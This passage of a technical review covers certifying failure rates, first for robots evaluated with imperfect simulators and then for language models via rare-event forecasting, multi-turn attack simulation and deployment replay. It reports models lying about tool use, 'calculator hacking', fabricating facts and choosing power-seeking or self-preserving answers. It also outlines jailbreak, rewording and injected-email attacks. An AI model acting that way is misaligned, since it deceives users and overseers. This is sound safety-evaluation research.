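With unlimited simulation, the first term vanishes. The real trials alone would give a variance of Var(Y)/n, so the simulator helps only if the differences vary less than the real outcomes do. Writing σ_Y and σ_f for the standard deviations and ρ for the correlation between real and simulated outcomes,

Var(Y − f) = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρ σ_Y σ_f

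This is smaller than σ_Y² exactly when ρ > σ_f/(2σ_Y). If the real and simulated outcomes have equal variances, the correlation must exceed 0.5.

In the drone example, suppose that all nine simulated failures happened in landings that also failed in reality. The correlation is then about 0.73, and the standard error is 3.9 percentage points, down from 5.6 with real landings alone. If none of the nine matched a real failure, the estimate would still be 22%, but its standard error would rise to 8.1 points, so the engineers would have done better to use only the real landings.

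Simulated and real outcomes have to be correlated from trial to trial, but studies of world models usually report a different correlation. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports 0.983, which is the correlation between the predicted and real average success rates of six controllers, each tested in the same 90 sessions. A world model could get all six averages right but predict failures in the wrong sessions, and the correlation between predicted and real outcomes within each controller's trials could then be close to zero.

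### SureSim on a real robot arm

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) turned the estimator into a method called SureSim. They tested it on a Franka Panda robot arm by estimating how well two controllers handle unfamiliar objects. One was a *diffusion policy*, a network that generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. It had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate. The other was π₀, a general-purpose controller that the team had adapted with 40 demonstrations for each of seven objects.

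There were about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen goods. The team made a 3D model of each one from a single photograph and took over 2,100 more models from a public library for the extra simulations. A run scored 0 if the robot never grasped the object and 1 if it completed the task, with partial scores in between.

A stochastic controller can succeed on one run and fail on another from the same starting position, which lowers the correlation between real and simulated results even if the simulator is good. The team therefore used the same random seeds in real and simulated trials. For each real starting position, they also ran the simulation from 20 slightly shifted positions and averaged the results. For the diffusion policy, they averaged the real scores too. Each of its 60 "paired trials" covered one object, with five real runs and 100 simulated ones, for a total of 300 runs on the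 robot.

For the diffusion policy, the real and simulated scores had an average correlation of 0.72. The 60 real scores alone gave a 90% confidence interval with an average width of 0.187. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced the width by 14.4%, to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach this width than real testing alone would have. For π₀, where the correlation was 0.59, it saved over 20%.

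The variances explain why the simulator helped in two of the tests and not in a third, which used only the three easier of π₀'s four starting positions:

| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.7 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.6 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

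For the diffusion policy, the variance fell by almost half, which in a very large sample would save almost half the trials. The actual saving was smaller, probably because SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials and so must allow for extreme values that have not yet appeared. The range of possible values is wider for a difference, which can lie between −1 and 1, than for a real score, which lies between 0 and 1.

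From the three easier positions, π₀ had an average real score of 0.983, so the simulator had almost no variation to predict. None of the SureSim variants did better than using the real trials alone. Extra simulations could not change that, because they shrink only the first term of the variance. Even when the simulator was useful, the interval for π₀ stopped narrowing after about 500 extra simulations.

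The estimator also assumes that the extra objects are like the real ones. In the test with four positions, π₀ had an average real score of 0.825. Its simulated scores averaged 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the library objects, so the corrected estimate is about 0.78. Some of this difference may be chance. But if the library objects are harder to grasp than toy vegetables, the estimate describes a harder test than the real one, and the rectifier can't reveal that because it uses only the paired objects. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and say that meeting it properly would take a much larger shared collection of real objects with matching 3D models.

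*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses an earlier, two-stage form of the method for a benchmark of fine manipulation, with scenes reconstructed from real ones as its simulator. This form computes one interval for the simulated average and another for the rectifier, then adds them. SureSim computes a single interval from all the data. In Badithela and colleagues' tests, it needed far fewer simulations than the two-stage form to reach the same interval width.

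### Choosing how much to rely on the simulator

The basic estimator gives the simulator full weight, so a poor simulator makes the result worse. A *control variate*, an older statistical technique, multiplies every simulated outcome by a weight β:

μ̂ = β · (1/N) Σ f(X_j) + (1/n) Σ ( Y_i − β f(X_i) )

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed β. It is the plain average of the real trials when β = 0 and the estimator above when β = 1. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) gives the general rule that the correction lowers the variance if β lies between zero and twice its best value. With unlimited simulation and equal variances, the best value is ρ, so β = 1 lowers the variance only if 1 < 2ρ, the same threshold of ρ > 0.5 as before.

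Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied control variates to self-driving cars and four-legged robots. They prove that with the best weight, the variance is

(1/n) · ( 1 − ρ² N/(N + n) ) · Var(Y)

This is never higher than the variance from real trials alone. With equal variances and unlimited simulation, the number of pairs that give the same precision as 100 real trials is:

| Correlation | Pairs needed, full weight | Pairs needed, best weight |
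|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 |

Engineers don't know the best weight in advance, so they have to estimate it from the same few pairs. *PPI++* (2023) tunes the weight automatically, but *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that with small samples the resulting intervals don't always improve on those from real data alone, contrary to what *PPI++* states. When outcomes follow a normal distribution, one version of the tuned method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is about 0.19 for 60 pairs and 0.35 for 20.

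### Do control-variate intervals hold as often as stated?

Badithela and colleagues raise a more serious objection to control variates, which is that Luo and colleagues' procedure uses an estimated variance where it needs the true variance or something larger. The procedure computes its confidence interval from Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance to limit how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. With few pairs, the variance estimated from them can be too small, and the interval then misses the true average more often than its confidence level permits.

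Badithela and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known average, using 100 pairs and a correlation of 0.97. At the lower confidence levels, control-variate intervals contained the true average less often than stated, and adding simulations made them worse. With one exception, at 99% confidence, they fell short of their stated confidence whenever they were narrower than SureSim's. SureSim's intervals contained the average at least as often as stated at every level. An engineer with real data can't make this check, because the true average is unknown.

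The interval from Chebyshev's inequality also widens quickly as the required confidence rises. Going from 90% to 99.99% confidence makes it about 32 times as wide. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative for outcomes with known limits, the same change makes the interval only about 1.8 times as wide.

Luo and colleagues anticipated part of the objection in *Sim2Val*. They say that estimating the weight from the same pairs adds a very small bias, which separate data would remove, and that engineers can use other kinds of interval. Their method also works for measurements without a known maximum, whereas SureSim requires one. But coverage seems more important for a certificate, because engineers can't state a confidence level for an interval whose error rate is unknown.

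### Doing without exact pairs

Exact pairs are hard to obtain for the drone because nobody can record every gust and reflection in a real landing. Luo and colleagues suggest looser pairings, such as matching the result of a real night drive in a city with the average result of simulated ones. Their later method doesn't need a matching simulation.

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the real outcome from the scenario. The training data can include simulations, tests of older controllers, or results from another country. The engineers apply the network to many scenarios from the operating distribution and correct its average with real trials, as before. Each correction must come from a trial that the network did not train on, so the engineers split the real trials into groups and compute each group's correction with a network trained on the other groups.

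One test used a robot arm that stacks blocks. The team had 5,000 simulated runs of one controller and 100 real runs of another. They also photographed 200 real starting arrangements without running the robot, which is much quicker than a full trial. A network predicted success from the starting picture alone, and using its predictions consistently reduced the variance of the estimated success rate.

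The largest reduction, 38.4%, came from a driving test with five earlier versions of a controller and 200 evaluations of the newest one. Closed-loop simulation stood in for the real world. The measurements available before each evaluation correlated at about 0.83 with its outcome. At that correlation, the control-variate formula gives a reduction of about 39% with the 257 extra scenarios the team had and 69% with an unlimited number, so the shortage of scenarios probably limited the gain.

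*X4Val*'s intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent trials approximately follow a normal distribution. The intervals are therefore only approximate for small samples, so a certificate based on a few dozen trials would need a different interval.

### Betting against wrong answers

A method by Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, needs no pairs and is valid for any number of trials. It tests every possible value μ of the true average by betting against it. For each value, a program starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and places a bet before each real trial. After the outcome y, between 0 and 1, the wealth becomes

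M_t(μ) = M_{t−1}(μ) · ( 1 + λ_t (y_t − μ) )

The stake λ_t is positive if the program bets on an outcome above μ and negative if it bets on one below. If μ is the true average, every bet is fair, so the wealth is a supermartingale, like the quantities used in barrier certificates. The chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The program rejects each μ whose wealth reaches 20, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval.

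The simulators serve only to choose the stakes. Each one supplies a predicted average and a predicted variance. The program averages these predictions, giving more weight to simulators that have predicted the real outcomes well so far. With m and v for the weighted mean and variance, the stake is

λ = (m − μ) / ( v + (m − μ)² )

unless this would risk all the wealth on one trial, in which case the program reduces it. (Users can also scale all the stakes down.)

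For the drone, let y be 1 if a landing fails and 0 if it succeeds. Simulator A predicts a failure rate of 0.1 with a variance of 0.09, and simulator B predicts 0.3 with a variance of 0.21. One round of betting against μ = 0.5 goes as follows:

1. The simulators start with equal weight, so m = 0.2 and v = 0.15.
2. The stake is (0.2 − 0.5)/(0.15 + 0.09) = −1.25, a bet that the landing will succeed.
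3. The real landing succeeds. The wealth becomes 1 + (−1.25)(0 − 0.5) = 1.625. A failure would have reduced it to 0.375, and if half of all landings really failed, the average would be exactly 1.
4. The program scores each simulator by how likely its prediction made the outcome, using a normal distribution with the simulator's mean and variance. The scores are 1.26 for A and 0.70 for B, so A's weight rises to 64%.

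If the next landings also succeed, the bets grow:

| Landing | Weight on A | Stake | Wealth after the landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −1.25 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 64% | −1.36 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 76% | −1.45 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 85% | −1.51 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 91% | −1.55 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 95% | −1.57 | 26.2 |

After six successes the wealth has passed 20, and the engineers can rule out a failure rate of 50%. If the simulators had wrongly predicted a failure rate of 0.8, with a variance of 0.16, the program would have bet on failure, and the first success would have cut its wealth to 0.4. Ruling out 50% would then have taken longer, but the interval would still be valid, because only real outcomes change the wealth and bets against the true failure rate are fair at any stake.

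The guarantee covers all the intervals at once, so engineers can check the result after every landing and stop whenever they like, which the binomial bound does not allow. Statisticians call this *anytime validity*. In this example, ruling out 50% this way takes one more landing than a binomial test planned in advance, which needs five successes.

*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) had sketched the combination two months earlier. The choice of bets comes from *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Chen, Mahboob and Weng), which gives a single estimate without an interval.

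### How much narrower are the intervals?

Chen and Weng tested the method on artificial data and on three robots. A humanoid followed joystick commands, a wheeled robot with an arm aligned its tool with small targets, and a four-legged robot stood still while a steel ball on a pendulum hit it. Compared with nine other methods, the betting intervals were 51.6% narrower on average, with a spread of 16 points. The reduction was about 10% for up to 10 trials, 32% for up to 30 and 37% for up to 50. A standard t-test sometimes gave even narrower intervals, but they missed the true average too often.

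The average leaves out SureSim, which Chen and Weng could apply only to the humanoid, so it doesn't measure how much betting improves on prediction-powered inference. Some of the other methods, such as Hoeffding's inequality, are known to be loose.

Most of the "simulators" were collections of artificial probability distributions rather than simulations of the robots. Chen and Weng used these collections for the wheeled and four-legged robots, the largest with 756 members. The program takes only a mean and a variance from each distribution, so each one serves as a guess at those two numbers. The collections worked well, which suggests that much of the gain comes from choosing stakes sensibly rather than from knowledge of the robot. For the humanoid, three versions of a physics simulation did about as well as the much larger artificial collections and narrowed the interval faster at the start.

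Pairing reduces the variation in real outcomes if the simulator can predict which trials will fail. Betting does not reduce it, so even a betting program given the true mean and variance would have to wait for enough real outcomes to reject the wrong values. SureSim, which uses pairing, is probably better for an engineer with an accurate simulator and matched trials. Betting suits an engineer who cannot match trials or wants to stop early.

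### Rare failures

All these methods estimate an average outcome, and they help very little when a drone rarely fails. Suppose the finished drone fails in 0.1% of a million simulated landings. The engineers fly 60 real landings, and all succeed, as do their simulated twins. Every difference is zero, so the corrected estimate is still 0.1%. Because the differences don't vary, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of 0.1% plus or minus 0.006%.

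That interval is unreliable, because a drone that fails once in 100 landings has a 55% chance of completing 60 without a failure, and the engineers would then report a failure rate a tenth of the true one.

Intervals that are valid for small samples avoid this error by staying wide. In the betting method, the largest stake that can't lose all the wealth multiplies it by almost 1/(1 − μ) after each success. After n successes the wealth is therefore below 1/(1 − μ)ⁿ, and it can reach 1/α only for values of μ above

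1 − α^(1/n)

This is exactly the binomial upper bound on the failure probability after n landings without a failure. At 95% confidence, the bound is 4.9% after 60 such landings, and perfect simulators would not lower it.

The same limit applies to every method that must be valid however bad the simulator is. A drone that fails in 4.5% of its landings has a 6.3% chance of completing 60 without a failure. If a method always reported a bound below 4.5% after 60 successes, it would be wrong about this drone more than 5% of the time. The simulated landings can't prevent that, because the method can't assume that they resemble the real ones. To certify a failure probability of 0.001, the engineers still need about 3,000 real landings without a failure, or an assumed limit on the simulator gap.

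The 60 pairs could still improve an estimate of the drone's average greatest distance from the centre line, but one can learn little from that average about the one landing in 1,000 that strays 2 metres. Luo and colleagues write in *Sim2Val* that measuring such extremes is critical but that their method does not cover it, and in *X4Val* they leave it to future work.

### Where the real trials come from

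The correction applies only to the conditions in which the real trials took place. If the engineers fly all 60 landings at a test field in dry weather, the rectifier measures the simulator's error for dry landings at that field. The corrected estimate is unbiased for those landings but may be biased for others, such as a customer's landing on a wet roof.

Engineers can reduce this problem by estimating the failure rate separately for each condition. Suppose 5% of the prototype's landings in real use will happen in fog. They fly 50 pairs in clear air and 10 in fog, and the corrected failure rates are 20% and 60%. Weighting these rates by how often each condition occurs gives 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 60% = 22%. Pooling all 60 pairs would give 27%, because a sixth of them were flown in fog. The fog estimate is rough with only 10 pairs, but its 5% weight limits how much an error in it affects the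 total.

The weights have to come from other data, such as weather records for the customers' roofs or footage from cameras mounted there before any drone arrives. Collecting this data requires no landings, so it costs much less than flying more pairs. But engineers can weight only the conditions they have thought to separate, and a hazard that never occurs at the test field, such as glare from a neighbouring glass tower, will be missing from the pairs no matter how many they fly.

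## Can a language model's failures in deployment be forecast before release?

A language model's developer can collect realistic inputs more easily than a drone engineer can, because the queries people send to each released model are recorded. The developer can also test the new model directly on those inputs, rather than equations that approximate it. Forecasting failures is still difficult because the horizon is long. Suppose an online shop's assistant answers a million queries a day and must never reveal another customer's address. If the developer tests 3,000 typical queries without a failure, the binomial bound on the failure rate is 0.001 per query, which still allows 1,000 failures a day. Showing that failures average at most one a day takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

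For a language model, the horizon is measured in queries or conversation turns instead of control steps. The predicted inputs are a sample of the messages users will probably send. A *judge*, usually another language model, checks each answer against the specification, because no formula can determine whether a paragraph of text is harmful.

### The risk of a single query

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution that it has just computed. The same question can therefore get a safe answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the *elicitation probability* p(x) of a query x as the probability that an answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Over n queries with one answer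 each,

P( at least one failure ) = 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(x_n))

Many tiny elicitation probabilities can therefore add up to a likely failure, as the drone's small risk per landing did over 1,000 landings.

Elicitation probabilities are useful because, like the drone's distance from its centre line, they show how close a test came to failing. A thousand safe answers show only that failures are fairly rare, but the elicitation probabilities for the same queries also show how steeply the risk rises towards the worst ones. Jones and colleagues extrapolate that rise to deployments far larger than the test.

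### Extrapolating to the worst query

They first convert each elicitation probability into a score,

ψ(x) = −ln( −ln p(x) )

which is higher for riskier queries. Extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, says that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of such scores takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* shape, for which the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score follows a straight line:

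ln P( score > ψ ) = aψ + b, with a < 0

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, and then the matching elicitation probability:

ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a, and p_n = exp( −exp(−ψ_n) )

In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of p_n by the same factor. For the shop's assistant, suppose that the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast keeps applying that factor:

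| One query in | Exponent | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.00000001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.000001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 0.00003 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 0.0004 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 0.003 | Forecast |

Nothing in the test came close to failing, yet on an average day one query would have about a 1 in 340 chance of revealing an address. (Two points are enough to show the arithmetic. The real method fits a line through ten.)

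The forecast depends heavily on the riskiest few test queries, which are drawn by chance. If the riskiest test query had an exponent of 5.5 instead of 6, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would be six times higher. Rare queries that are dangerous for a different reason are a worse problem. Suppose one query in 20,000 contains a pasted email that tricks the assistant into revealing addresses. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of including none of these, and a line fitted to the riskiest ordinary queries cannot predict them.

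### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The team used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with the results on much larger sets. They also had a model write 100,000 *system prompts*, the standing instructions a business gives its assistant, and measured how often these led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of 10. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

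| Forecast | Error, top-ten fit | Error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: risk of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances: share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Dangerous substances: chance of any failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: risk of the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

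An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, but 72% of those forecasts fell within a factor of 10, so a minority must have been very wrong. The error for the worst system prompt was much smaller, partly because the behaviour was so common, and a probability near 1 leaves little room for error. Forecasts of the worst query's risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of the experiments on dangerous substances measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, which can be calculated without generating any answers. This measurement understates the risk because a model can word the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller test with generated answers, forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

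The forecasts have no confidence level, so they are not certificates. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They did not test forecasts for deployments more than 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running all of them.

### Measuring small risks with fewer answers

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of any harmful answer rather than of one fixed sentence. They first show why one answer per request is not enough. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models, without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful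 answer. It also looked at least as safe as Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after 1,000 answers per request.

Answering every request 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so the team uses importance sampling, drawing answers from an unsafe version of the same model. To create this version, they measure the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then add that difference to its activity while it writes. This makes harmful answers common, and standard importance weights correct for the change. To keep these weights moderate, they blend the unsafe model with the original or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. The method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴.

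Below that level the method is largely unchecked. The reference estimates came from 10,000 answers per request, and the comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answers. A published estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4 may be right, but nobody could confirm it by sampling. The estimate would be too low if the original model sometimes fails in a way that the unsafe version rarely does.

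The team then had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, giving 7,725 queries. They used 30% of these to predict the risk in the remaining 70%. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, then

P( the worst of n new queries has a risk above τ ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 5 of about 2,300 test queries exceed τ, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will too. The predictions agreed well with the results, but the test was easy. The "deployment" set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set. If the team split the queries purely at random, as their description suggests, the evaluation set also contained a reworded version of nearly every request in the deployment set.

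Work on rare outputs began with models in which only the input is random. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small models that always choose their most likely token, and asked how often a random input makes the model produce one particular token. Searching over inputs gave lower average errors than a method that recombines pieces of the model's internal activity. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that for the rarest tokens the search often finds no input that produces the token and returns an estimate of exactly zero. The original comparison corrected these zeros using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

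Parulekar and Liu instead apply multilevel splitting to the model's internal activity to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Their method had less bias than the older activity method, but the older one scored better when underestimates were heavily penalized, because it tends to overestimate. A safety assessor might prefer a method that tends to overestimate, although its estimates are not proven upper bounds.

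Later methods focus on a fixed query. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains why guiding the search is hard. The ideal guide would use the probability, after every token, that the answer will end in failure, and before the first token that probability is the number the developer wants to estimate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) checks its estimates against plain sampling for an event with a probability of about 9 in 100,000. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of finding likely examples of a rare behaviour, so that developers can see what the behaviour would look like.

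In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) predict a lower bound on how many answers a model will generate for a query before the first unsafe one. They use methods that medical researchers developed to analyze survival times.

### A proven bound on the wrong side

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the probability that a model answers a given query harmfully, without needing a confidence level (*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*). All possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the model supplies the exact probability of each branch. A program explores the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm. Whenever it reaches harmful text, it adds that branch's probability to a total. The true probability of harm can't be lower than this total, however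 badly the program chose its branches.

Suppose the shop's assistant begins its answer with "Sorry" with probability 0.999 and with "Sure" with probability 0.001. After "Sure", it reveals the address 20% of the time. A program that explores only answers beginning with "Sure" proves that the failure probability is at least 0.0002. If the assistant also reveals the address in 1% of the answers that begin with "Sorry", the true probability is about 0.01, 50 times higher. A high lower bound therefore proves that a model is dangerous, but a low one may only mean that the program did not explore the answers that contain most of the failures.

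In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, their lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer was 4 × 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling with the same budget found no harmful answer and gave an upper bound of 0.05, so the true probability could lie anywhere between two bounds that differ by a factor of more than 100,000. They say their harmful examples show that the model "cannot be certified for safety". That seems too strong, since the lower bound is consistent with a limit of one in a million. It rules out only limits below 4 × 10⁻⁷, including zero.

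The same tree gives an upper bound on the failure probability if the program searches for *harmless* answers instead. If it finds complete harmless answers with a total probability of 0.7, the failure probability is at most 0.3. To prove a limit of 0.001, it would have to find harmless answers with a total probability of 0.999, which is realistic for a one-word answer but not for a page of text that the model could phrase in countless ways. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) also computes deterministic bounds for a given query by systematically exploring the possible outputs.

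### Conversations

Users often get a harmful answer over several turns when a direct request would fail. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, treat a whole conversation as one run. For each of 68 dangerous goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, they prepared 100 questions that sound more innocent than the goal, and linked questions with similar meanings. A simulated user moves from question to question at random. An adaptive version tends to move closer to the goal when the model answers and away when it refuses. The conversation counts as a failure if any answer fulfills the goal.

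The questions in a conversation depend on the earlier answers, but separate conversations are independent, so the binomial bound still applies. Wang and colleagues ran 50 conversations per goal and type of user, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows 95% intervals for the probability that a conversation about cybercrime fails, with medians over 40 goals. The random user asks unrelated questions and begins a fifth of them with a standard *jailbreak*, a text meant to disable the model's refusals.

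| Model | Random user with jailbreaks | Adaptive user |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 32–61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 39–68% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 57–83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 54–81% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. With 50 conversations at this confidence level, even a model that never failed would get an upper bound of 7%, the same as Nova Premier's. Single-question tests missed much of the risk. For DeepSeek-R1, the certified lower bound was at least 5 percentage points above the single-question failure rate in 157 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime goal and user type.

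The intervals hold only for Wang and colleagues' simulated users. Hardly any real user behaves like a random walk towards a crime, so a bound of 20% for Claude Sonnet 4 does not mean that a fifth of real conversations about computer security go wrong. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend importance sampling to conversations with a simulated user but have not tested the extension.

### Replaying real conversations

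In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. They take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next answer. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, they run the same grader on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

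The main test concerned GPT-5.4, whose forecasts came from conversations with GPT-5.2. Some of the results, in cases per 100,000 answers, were:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
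| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Calculator hacking" is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team later found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release.

OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that forecasts of misbehaviour rates across three releases had a median error of a factor of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others. A harder test is to beat a forecast that rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were more accurate than this baseline for 11 of the 20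 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. They did better on the kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where they were more accurate for 8 of 11.

For a certificate, the direction of the errors is more worrying than their average size. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, five forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of 2, and all five were too low. The worst, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. Judging by these figures, that forecast seems to have been based on about three cases in 200,000 replayed answers. The binomial upper bound would then have been about 4 per 100,000 at 95% confidence, and the actual rate was nine times higher.

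Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations to find the cause of the forecast errors. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real service. The team suspects a mismatch in how the two systems generated answers, and has since removed it. Without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

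The GPT-5.4 results above use forecasts that the team registered after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. The team had registered an earlier set before release, then improved the software after release and registered the new set.

Agents that edit files and call other programs are harder to replay, since an untested model should not act on live systems. The team therefore had a language model simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. When a second model had to pick the real record out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Without the extra information, that figure was only 11.6%.

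### When use changes

All these methods assume that future queries resemble the sampled ones. The factor of 2.5 gives some idea of how much error ordinary changes in ChatGPT traffic cause. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with an older sample, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 called WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

Traffic also shifts while a model is in use. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more from week to week within a release than between successive releases, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of that. The team warns that its results do not cover a sudden expansion of what a model can do. For example, if the shop's assistant gains the power to issue refunds, people will start asking for them, and last month's conversations contain no such requests.

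A replay also keeps the old model's earlier replies. If the new model is warmer, users may confide in it more over twenty turns, but the replay shows only the new model's next answer to a conversation that the old model shaped. The team reports that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve its forecasts in early experiments.

### Users who search for failures

A sample of past queries comes mostly from people who want help, but someone who wants the model to fail will reword a request until it works. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated risk of failure of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the most effective of 25 innocent-looking rewordings by Angell and colleagues raised it to 0.28. The average risk over rewordings doesn't describe this user, who keeps the one that works. A user can also succeed by repeating the same query, since one with a risk of 0.0014 per attempt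 has an even chance of causing a failure within about 500 attempts.

Jones and colleagues consider only attackers who do not adapt. Wang and colleagues include one who adapts, and the cybercrime table shows that the most dangerous strategy depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 failed more often with the adaptive user, while DeepSeek-R1 failed more often with the random user and jailbreaks. A certificate based on one kind of attacker therefore can't cover attackers in general, and a model trained to resist the tested strategy may remain vulnerable to others.

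### Errors by the judge

If a judge detects only a fraction s of failures, we must divide the bound on the failure rate by s. A judge that detects 80% of failures raises a bound of 0.001 to 0.00125, which is tolerable. But s is hard to measure when failures are rare, and it may be close to zero for a kind of failure nobody has thought of. False alarms make the failure rate look too high. If one shop query in 100,000 causes a failure and the judge wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, about 99% of the flagged answers are good.

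Nazeri and colleagues mostly judge answers by a list of forbidden words, so an answer that names a chemical only to warn against it counts as harmful, and their proven lower bound includes it. Williams and colleagues use the same grader before and after release. This makes the comparison fair, but if the grader always misses some kind of deception, the forecast and the measured outcome will both omit it and still agree.

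Their search for new kinds of misbehaviour in real traffic shows how much a result can depend on the judge. From about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, they conclude at 95% confidence that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000. The calculation assumes that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit never misses one that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for the second assumption is that the audit found calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

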